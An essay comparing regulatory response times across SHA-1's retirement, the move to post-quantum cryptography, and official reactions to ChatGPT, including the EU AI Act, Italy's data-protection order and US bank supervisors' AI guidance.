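Schneier thought the result made SHA-1 unfit for digital signatures. The result did not affect uses in which collisions are unimportant, such as message authentication, in which two parties use a shared secret key to check that nobody has altered a message. This difference explains much of the long delay that followed.

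### NIST's advice and its moving deadline

The news was awkward for NIST, which had said only a week earlier that there were no successful attacks on SHA-1. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin pointed this out in a mailing-list message reproduced in *SHA-1 cracked* (Rose, 2005).

NIST already had a replacement in SHA-2, a stronger family of hash functions it had published in August 2002. In August 2004, it had also announced plans to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because computers were getting faster.

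The attack improved within months. In August 2005, *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (Schneier, 2005) discussed further work that reduced the number of operations needed to about 2⁶³. Schneier repeated the saying "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," which he attributed to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency.

On 15 March 2006, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and to use only SHA-2 for them after 2010 (NIST 2022). The guidance lag was 393 days. The attack had made collisions thousands of times easier to compute, but NIST kept the 2010 deadline it had chosen beforehand.

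The deadline then slipped. According to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022), NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, meaning agencies could still use it if they accepted the risk. In 2013, it disallowed SHA-1 in signatures, with limited exceptions. NIST wrote the policy for federal agencies, so banks, shops and software companies could ignore it.

### How browser makers ended it on the web

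The web used SHA-1 mainly in certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check which encryption key belongs to a website. An attacker who can find suitable collisions can obtain a certificate for a harmless site and copy its signature onto a forged certificate for a bank.

People had already done something similar with MD5, an older hash function that Wang and others broke in 2004. In 2012 analysts discovered Flame, espionage software whose makers had used an MD5 collision to make it look like a genuine Microsoft product. Microsoft had still been using MD5 in part of its licensing system eight years after the break.

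Certificate companies kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after NIST's 2013 limit, until browser makers forced them to stop. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from January 2017. In September 2014 Google said that Chrome would soon show warnings on sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired in 2017 or later. This was a strong threat because customers leave an online shop when their browser warns them about it. The certificate companies and browser makers agreed to ban new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016.

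In October 2015, some sellers were asking to go on issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year when researchers estimated that renting enough computing power to find a collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000. The sellers withdrew the request. Even so, the payment company Worldpay found in early 2016 that thousands of its card terminals could not use SHA-2, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed to let it have a few more SHA-1 certificates.

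Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public certificate authorities on 25 January 2017. On 23 February, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with different contents but the same hash. Finding it took about 2⁶³ computations. Google makes Chrome and helped produce the collision, so the 29-day gap was probably not luck. Microsoft, which had been the first to announce a cutoff date, did not finish blocking the certificates until May.

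| Event | Date | Days since the 2005 attack | Days since the 2017 collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST publishes SHA-2 | 1 August 2002 | −929 | −5,320 |
| NIST advises agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures | 15 March 2006 | 393 | −3,998 |
| NIST's limit on new signatures takes full effect | 31 December 2013 | 3,241 | −1,150 |
| Chrome rejects SHA-1 certificates | 25 January 2017 | 4,362 | −29 |
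| First public collision | 23 February 2017 | 4,391 | 0 |
| NIST announces full retirement | 15 December 2022 | 6,512 | 2,121 |
| Retirement takes effect | 31 December 2030 | 9,450 | 5,059 |

NIST had a replacement for SHA-1 ready before the 2005 attack and gave clear advice 13 months after it. Most websites took almost 11 more years to follow that advice, switching just before the first practical attack.

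### Why the last stage takes until 2030

NIST took nearly six years after the collision to announce SHA-1's full retirement, and it gave suppliers another eight years. After 2030 it will move any validated encryption module (a product tested by an approved laboratory) that still offers SHA-1 to a historical list, and federal agencies will not be able to buy it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*, NIST computer scientist Chris Celi urges companies to submit updated modules early because a backlog often builds up before a deadline. According to Vumetric's article, there are 2,272 validated modules with SHA-1.

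The 25-year delay was less serious than it looks. Most of the uses that NIST still allowed after 2013, such as message authentication and checking old signatures, did not depend on the property that the researchers had broken, so NIST could reasonably let them continue until the equipment was next replaced.

The drawback of a late final date is that programmers will use whatever a product offers. Linus Torvalds chose SHA-1 for Git, the system in which most programmers now store their code, in April 2005, two months after Schneier's post. Git's developers added a check for known collision attacks in 2017, but most Git projects still identify their files with SHA-1. In January 2020 two researchers used a more flexible kind of collision to forge an identity in PGP, an email encryption system, and estimated that repeating the attack would cost about $45,000. An earlier final date might have got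 SHA-1 out of Git and PGP sooner, though NIST has no power over either.

### What Shor's algorithm threatens

SHA-1 failed because people found a cleverer attack. Quantum computers threaten a different part of cryptography, public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over the internet. RSA, one common method, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out the primes from their product is extremely hard.

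In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can choose 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and this sequence repeats every four powers. Raising 7 to half of four gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, and these are the two primes.

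No ordinary computer can find the length of the pattern for the 617-digit numbers that RSA commonly uses. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Shor's algorithm makes that combination cancel out almost everywhere except at values that reveal the length. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most websites and Bitcoin. Shor's algorithm has little effect on hash functions or on encryption in which both sides already share a secret key.

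Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer, and NSA (2026) says that adversaries are already recording them. SHA-1 offered attackers no similar advantage, because a collision found in 2017 could not help someone who needed to forge a signature in 2010.

### From the algorithm to the standards

For two decades, officials said little in public. In August 2015, nearly 21 years after Shor presented his quantum factoring algorithm, the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms in the near future. NIST issued a formal call for designs on 20 December 2016.

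Cryptographers submitted 82 designs, and NIST published the 69 that met its requirements so that anyone could attack them. After three rounds of elimination, it picked four winners in July 2022, and it published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. The process took 2,793 days, or a little under eight years.

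| Event | Date | Years since Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| NSA announces a future move | August 2015 | 20.7 |
| NIST calls for designs | 20 December 2016 | 22.1 |
| First three standards | 13 August 2024 | 29.7 |
| NIST proposes dates for retiring old methods | 12 November 2024 | 30.0 |
| NIST publishes its final transition report | 27 October 2026 | 31.9 |
| Old methods disallowed | End of 2035 | 41.1 |

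Researchers spent much of the eight years attacking the candidate designs, and it was time well spent. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that he could recover a key for Rainbow, one of the three finalists for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. In July 2022 NIST kept another design, SIKE, as a possible later standard. Within weeks two researchers in Leuven had broken it in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had survived years of study. A quicker contest might have made one of them a standard, and governments would then have been moving their secrets to a design that an ordinary computer could break.

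As with SHA-1, browser makers acted before the standard was final. Google switched on a draft version of ML-KEM for ordinary Chrome users in April 2024, four months before the final version came out. It ran the new method alongside an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker would have to break both. By October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement.

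Signatures are much further behind, partly because post-quantum signatures are larger. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, listed signature lengths of 384 bytes for a strong version of RSA and 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA. A browser checks several signatures each time it connects to a site, so the difference adds up. Changing certificates also requires thousands of organisations to act together, whereas Google could change Chrome by itself.

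### How fast the deadlines moved

Three months after the standards came out, NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed deprecating the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallowing all versions after 2035. A presidential memorandum had already made 2035 the government's target in May 2022.

The estimated size of the quantum computer an attacker would need then fell sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague had calculated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million qubits of realistic quality, working for eight hours. On 21 May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, working for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits might need only minutes to break the elliptic curve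 that protects Bitcoin.

Google brought its own deadline forward to 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NIST was slower, and Regenscheid was still presenting 2030 and 2035 as the proposed dates ten months after Gidney's estimate.

The first large official change came in June 2026. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, President Trump signed an order that gives agencies until 2030 to adopt post-quantum key agreement in their most valuable and sensitive systems, and until 2031 for post-quantum signatures. Other systems have until 2035. Otto overstates the order by saying it moves the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

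NIST (2026) published its final report on 27 October, 524 days after Gidney's estimate. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) wrote that the report supports the June order. The final date is still 2035, but the intermediate date became stricter. The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

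The trend is similar in other countries. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, collected official dates from 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators repeatedly chose earlier ones. He writes for organisations planning a migration and has some interest in presenting it as urgent, but the American record fits his account.

If the new estimates prompted the changes in official dates, the White House took 13 months to respond and NIST took 17. The order of events is consistent with this but does not prove it. A 20-fold cut in the estimated number of qubits needed also does not show when a machine of that size will exist, so NIST could defend keeping 2035 as the deadline for ordinary systems while setting an earlier one for sensitive systems.

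### Weaknesses that AI found

In late 2026 the forecast also had to change because AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, including in the mathematics behind the new standards.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard in so many dimensions. NIST chose structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys shorter but might also help an attacker. At the end of November, Anthropic published results found by AI, including a quantum algorithm for exploiting those patterns.

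Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and they published their assessment two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that if the standards were made larger in a certain way, their resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes people actually use, however, the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, likewise wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

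The group advised everyone to continue with the transition, since a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and developing more standards based on other designs. NIST had begun to broaden its standards in March 2025, when it chose HQC as a second method for agreeing on keys. HQC uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to its existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

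A separate warning on 2 December caused more alarm. The NSA urged operators of military and classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, it said these discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Many readers thought the NSA meant the lattice results, and Otto reported the two together. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

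Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics and are not new. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

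The NSA published its disclosure and its advice together, so the guidance lag measured from public disclosure was zero days. The companies had told the government in advance, unlike the chip companies in the Spectre and Meltdown case. However, they have chosen not to publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly the government acted.

The advice changed, but most of the deadlines did not. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve, including some that secure websites and sign software. It suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that cannot yet switch to quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Matishak and Martin. The date from which new national security purchases must use those algorithms remained 1 January 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) notes that Britain's NCSC adopted a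 more urgent tone but kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own dates much further, and now plan to finish migrating in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They know what the weaknesses are, while most other organisations have to guess. But two young companies with modern software can migrate more easily than a government with equipment built up over decades. Official dates may still move too, as only three days had passed since the NSA's warning.

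### Was eight years too slow?

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test for whether a migration will finish in time. Some data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years the migration will take exceed the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. For example, if a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and a quantum computer can break its old encryption in 15 years, the total of 18 is three years too long. Records sent during the last three years of the migration will become readable before their 10 years of secrecy are over.

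NIST does poorly on this test. Shor's algorithm revealed the threat 22 years before NIST called for designs, and for most of that time nobody was developing a standard. If NIST had issued its call ten years earlier, organisations might now be finishing their migration. Websites took nearly 11 years to follow NIST's advice on SHA-1. At that pace, users of the 2024 standards would finish migrating in mid-2035. The move from SHA-1 was easier, because the replacement hash functions already existed and produced strings only slightly longer.

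NIST's decision to wait can be defended because its early options were poor. In 2006 cryptographers had only just begun to develop the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM, and the older alternatives had very large keys or other limits. An early standard could have been too slow for people to accept, or could have had weaknesses nobody had noticed, and replacing it would have meant a second migration. NIST also knew by 2016 that no quantum computer able to break existing public-key encryption was close. It used the time to prepare standards before such a machine arrived, whereas bank supervisors did not have rules ready in time for Bitcoin or the cloud.

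Preparing early is partly a precaution, and some of the work goes unused. After the attack on SHA-1, NIST ran a competition for a hash function built on a different principle, in case SHA-2 also failed. It published the result, SHA-3, in August 2015. SHA-2 has remained secure, and NIST's policy at the time was that nobody needed to switch. The competition took several years of expert work but gave NIST practice in running an open contest, an approach it used again for the post-quantum standards.

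The strongest criticism concerns the years after a standard exists. Equipment sold today may still be in use in 2040, and the NSA warns that the built-in code that checks a device's software can be difficult or impossible to change later. Deadlines for buying equipment therefore matter more than deadlines for retiring it, and NIST could have urged manufacturers, well before it chose the algorithms, to leave room for larger keys. But small organisations that replace their encryption in a hurry may leave gaps that ordinary criminals can exploit without a quantum computer. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, called for faster work on sensitive and complex systems but a measured approach for most users.

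## ChatGPT, 2022

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released a free chatbot called ChatGPT to the public. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, write essays and draft computer code. A million people signed up within five days. Pupils and office workers were using ChatGPT by Christmas, whereas Shor's algorithm had worried mainly specialists for two decades.

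The official responses took between four months and several years, and some have yet to take effect.

| Step | Date | Days since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Italy restricts ChatGPT under data-protection law | 30 March 2023 | 120 |
| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| China signs the final rules | 10 July 2023 | 222 |
| China's rules apply | 15 August 2023 | 258 |
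| US president signs an executive order | 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| EU adopts the AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 561 |
| NIST publishes its generative AI profile | 26 July 2024 | 604 |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| EU adopts amendments to the AI Act | 8 July 2026 | 1,316 |
| US bank examiners receive a framework for AI | 4 November 2026 | 1,435 |
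| First high-risk requirements of the AI Act apply | 2 December 2027 | 1,828 |
| Last high-risk requirements apply | 2 August 2028 | 2,072 |

Some of the earliest reactions concerned homework. In early January 2023 New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school computers, partly because it feared cheating. On 3 February, 65 days after the release, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, said that ChatGPT showed why Europe needed the AI law it was already negotiating. His remark is a better end point for the recognition lag than the school ban because it concerned the technology as a whole.

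### Why Italy was first

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an existing EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 58 lets an authority temporarily stop a company from processing personal data while it investigates.

The immediate cause of the Garante's order was a bug that, on 20 March 2023, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante opened its inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), and issued its order ten days after the bug occurred. This was a very quick response to the bug, but it came four months after ChatGPT's release, although most of the Garante's objections had applied since the first day.

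*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists those objections. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but nothing checked users' ages.

The procedure was also short because the Garante's president signed the order alone, under an emergency power. Il Foglio (2023), an Italian newspaper, reported that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member panel confirmed it within a month, which the panel did on 8 April. The authority could therefore act before hearing the company, whereas the Basel Committee's practice is to consult for 90 days before it decides.

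The order covered the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from the country. Talks began within a week. On 11 April the Garante set out its terms in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, and offer a way to correct or erase false information about them. It also had to ask users their age and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

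Italy could move before China or the United States because it had a law in force. France and Germany had the same law but moved later. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so each national authority could act without waiting for another. The other authorities chose to coordinate, and on 13 April they set up a joint task force, which published its preliminary findings in May 2024, 540 days after ChatGPT's release. The Garante was also more willing to use its emergency power, which it had used eight weeks earlier against Replika, a virtual companion chatbot.

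The Italian order bound one company under the GDPR, a law then seven years old, so it was neither guidance nor a new rule. It changed what OpenAI offered faster than any text written for the purpose. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so it gave the Garante no power over whether a chatbot might help someone write malicious software. An age check that relies on what users declare also won't stop a twelve-year-old who lies. In a decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

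### China's rules and the American order

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies were hurrying to launch rivals. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba unveiled its own chatbot. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data was truthful and accurate, which no company training on the open internet could guarantee. The final version required only effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted research and in-house uses that do not serve the public. The administration and six other agencies issued the rules without a legislative vote, much as Chinese agencies had restricted bitcoin in 2013.

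Chinese regulators could also build on rules that three agencies had signed on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. These rules governed "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters content. They dealt mainly with faked images and voices, but also covered programs that write text or hold a conversation. Strictly, China's rule lag for chatbots is therefore minus five days. The 222 days is the time it took to write a rule aimed mainly at chatbots.

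US President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for companies, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, was that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations report the work and the results of safety tests to the government. No model was known to have used that much computation at the time.

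President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, 448 days after it was issued. Like issuing the order, revoking it required no vote in Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not adopted it, so the reporting duty lost its legal basis when the order was revoked.

NIST's work under the order lasted longer. The order gave the institute 270 days to write a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published the *Generative AI Profile* on 26 July 2024, the last day allowed. The profile describes 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for a model's confident false statements, and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. It also suggests more than 200 actions, all voluntary for companies.

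NIST had published the general framework on 26 January 2023, only 57 days after ChatGPT, but Congress had requested it two years earlier. Its advice on testing and accountability applies to chatbots as to any AI system. Guidance on confabulation came only with the profile, so 604 days is the fairer measure of the guidance lag.

### How ChatGPT upset the AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 588 days before ChatGPT's release. The Act would regulate AI by purpose. It would ban a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Systems used for tasks with serious consequences, such as deciding who gets a loan or marking exams, would count as high-risk, and their suppliers would have to test, document and supervise them.

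A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme. When a bank buys a program made for scoring loan applicants, the supplier knows what the program is for and can test it for that. If the bank instead builds the same tool on OpenAI's model, it is using a model that OpenAI did not intend for credit scoring. The bank does not know what data OpenAI trained on and cannot change the model. Each company could reasonably say that the other should do the testing.

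EU negotiators were discussing how the AI Act should treat general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, suggested leaving these systems largely outside the Act. In May 2022 the French presidency suggested bringing some of them in. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left most of the detail to a later decision.

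ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose AI models urgent for the EU. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of these models. That November France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct. France and Germany also had promising model developers to protect. The deal of 8 December kept binding duties but split them into tiers. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, shows that Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's text.

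Every maker of such a model must give technical information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. This at least partly solves the bank's difficulty. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce society-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

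The EU's response time is often given as the 373 days to the political agreement, but lawyers still had to finish the text, and both institutions had to approve it. The rule lag, measured to signature, is 561 days. Even this understates how long the EU's procedure takes, because a complete draft already existed when ChatGPT appeared. The Act took 1,149 days from proposal to signature.

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their makers since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The application lag is therefore up to 1,706 days for the models used in ChatGPT's first two years, if they are still offered by then.

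### What the EU postponed in 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and many companies and national authorities were not ready. The Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements were due to start.

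The EU took 231 days to change the law, a fifth of the time it had taken to write it. The amendments delayed the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028. They also softened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the duties for general-purpose models did not change.

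Companies that already offered AI systems generating text, images or sound, such as ChatGPT, got a shorter extension, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty, one of the few in the Act that clearly apply to the chatbot itself, began 1,463 days after ChatGPT's release.

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those whose makers could have foreseen such use but did not take adequate precautions. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had caused an outcry by producing sexualised pictures of real women on request. Parliament and the governments added the rule to a proposal that had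 been about postponement, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Adding a new rule to a bill already before the legislature is evidently quick, as it was with the chapter on general-purpose models in 2023.

### The missing European standards

A main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify that level. European law usually leaves such details to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. A company that follows their official standards has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

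In May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's researchers count one finished standard, published in October 2026, on how AI suppliers should manage quality. The rest are still in preparation.

The request came more than a year before the Act was final, so the engineers began work on requirements that politicians were still changing. The engineers also decide by consensus, and the 23 months they were given was short compared with the cases in cryptography and computer memory.

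Until the standards exist, a supplier can still comply, but it has to interpret the Act itself and risk being wrong. The organisations that check certain products before sale also have no common standard to check against. Banks are among those waiting for the standards. Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing companies, reminded its members that systems for judging a person's creditworthiness are high-risk. It also described the Commission's original plan to apply the high-risk requirements once standards were available, or in December 2027 at the latest.

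Legislators preferred fixed dates, and I think they were right. Many of the experts who write standards work for companies that the requirements will bind, and making the law wait for their agreement gives them a reason not to hurry. But the requirements may now take effect before the standards are ready, and the EU would then have to choose between enforcing vague requirements and postponing them again.

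Loan applicants have some protection in the meantime. On 7 December 2023, the day before the deal on the AI Act, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. People have rights against such decisions, including a right to human review. Existing law was therefore applied to both ChatGPT and credit scoring years before the Act will apply to credit scoring, though it may still be insufficient for the specific problems of AI, as the European Commission states on its explanatory page, *AI Act*.

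The Commission has not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and 23 days before the duties began. Signing the code helps a company show that it complies, but does not bring the presumption of conformity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn companies' safety practices into legal requirements.

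### Central banks see a risk

The Financial Stability Board published a report on AI on 1 November 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. It warned that financial firms might come to depend on a few outside suppliers and on models that nobody could explain.

After ChatGPT's release, authorities began to cover AI in their regular reports on threats to the financial system. The Bank of England raised it in its *Financial Stability Report* of 6 December 2023, 371 days after the release. Eight days later the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, named the use of AI in finance as a vulnerability for the first time. The European Central Bank published a special chapter on the subject in May 2024, and the FSB returned to it in November 2024.

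Cloud computing had already raised many of the same concerns, but there was an added danger that banks relying on the same few models might all sell the same assets at once. These reports contained little practical guidance for banks on what to do when an employee wanted to use a chatbot to answer customers.

Supervisors' advice on AI came later and unevenly. In May 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles for managing model risk, which cover AI, but it had consulted on them before ChatGPT existed. Hong Kong's central bank was among the first to deal specifically with generative AI. On 19 August 2024, 628 days after ChatGPT's release, it told banks how to protect customers and said it wanted a person to stay involved in the early stages of any chatbot that customers use. The Swiss supervisor followed in December 2024 with guidance on AI more generally.

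### The US guidance that stopped short of chatbots

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already issued guidance on models to American banks on 4 April 2011. The agencies asked banks to treat any model as a possible source of loss, have independent staff test it, and keep checking its results. This works well for a program that estimates how many borrowers will default, because the bank can later count the defaults. A chatbot is harder to check because it may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may change the model without much notice. It was also debatable whether the guidance covered chatbots, since it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates.

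On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, including chatbots, and "agentic" AI that carries out tasks by itself, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

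Novelty is an odd reason to leave chatbots out of the guidance, because people usually want advice about new things, and after 1,234 days chatbots were no longer so new. The agencies had a better argument, that methods for testing credit models might give banks false comfort about chatbots. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does give banks some direction. Under one footnote, banks' own risk management decides what controls such tools need, and under another, supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The timing was still awkward, since Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview only ten days earlier.

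By June, before the written guidance was updated, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Eight days later, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) described state attorneys general who wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. In October *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up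 efforts to contain AI's risks.

### A framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term for what federal law used to call artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework mostly covers chatbots and agents, which the April guidance left out.

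It has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. This idea is close to the Commission's thinking in 2021, but works better here because an examiner looks at a particular use in a particular bank.

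A person can supervise a system by approving each action before it happens ("human in the loop"), or by watching the system and being able to step in ("human on the loop"). A bank that lets an agent make thousands of small refunds a day could hardly have staff approve each one, but it could set a limit and have someone monitor the total.

The framework also places few demands on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the text creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and most of the framework's suggestions are steps a bank "may" take. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, with a human reviewing the result, and expects to update it regularly.

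I would count the framework as guidance and put the federal supervisors' guidance lag at 1,435 days, more than twice Hong Kong's. If guidance had to say what is expected, the framework would not qualify, and the supervisors' response would still be right-censored after 1,466 days. That definition seems too strict to me, because a bank that knows what an examiner will ask has a fair idea of what it should be able to answer. However, a bank cannot tell from the text which answers are good enough.

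### Should the count start with GPT-3?

OpenAI described GPT-3, an earlier large language model, in a paper of 28 May 2020. GPT-3 could already write plausible essays, and the model behind ChatGPT was an improved version, trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The paper was arguably the true announcement, in which case every response time here should be 916 days longer.

Changing the start date also changes the ratio between the two response times. Counting from ChatGPT, the AI Act took almost five times as long as the Italian order. Counting from GPT-3, the Act took 1,477 days and the order 1,036, a ratio of about 1.4. The gap between them is 441 days under either count, so, as with the cloud, the interval is the safer figure.

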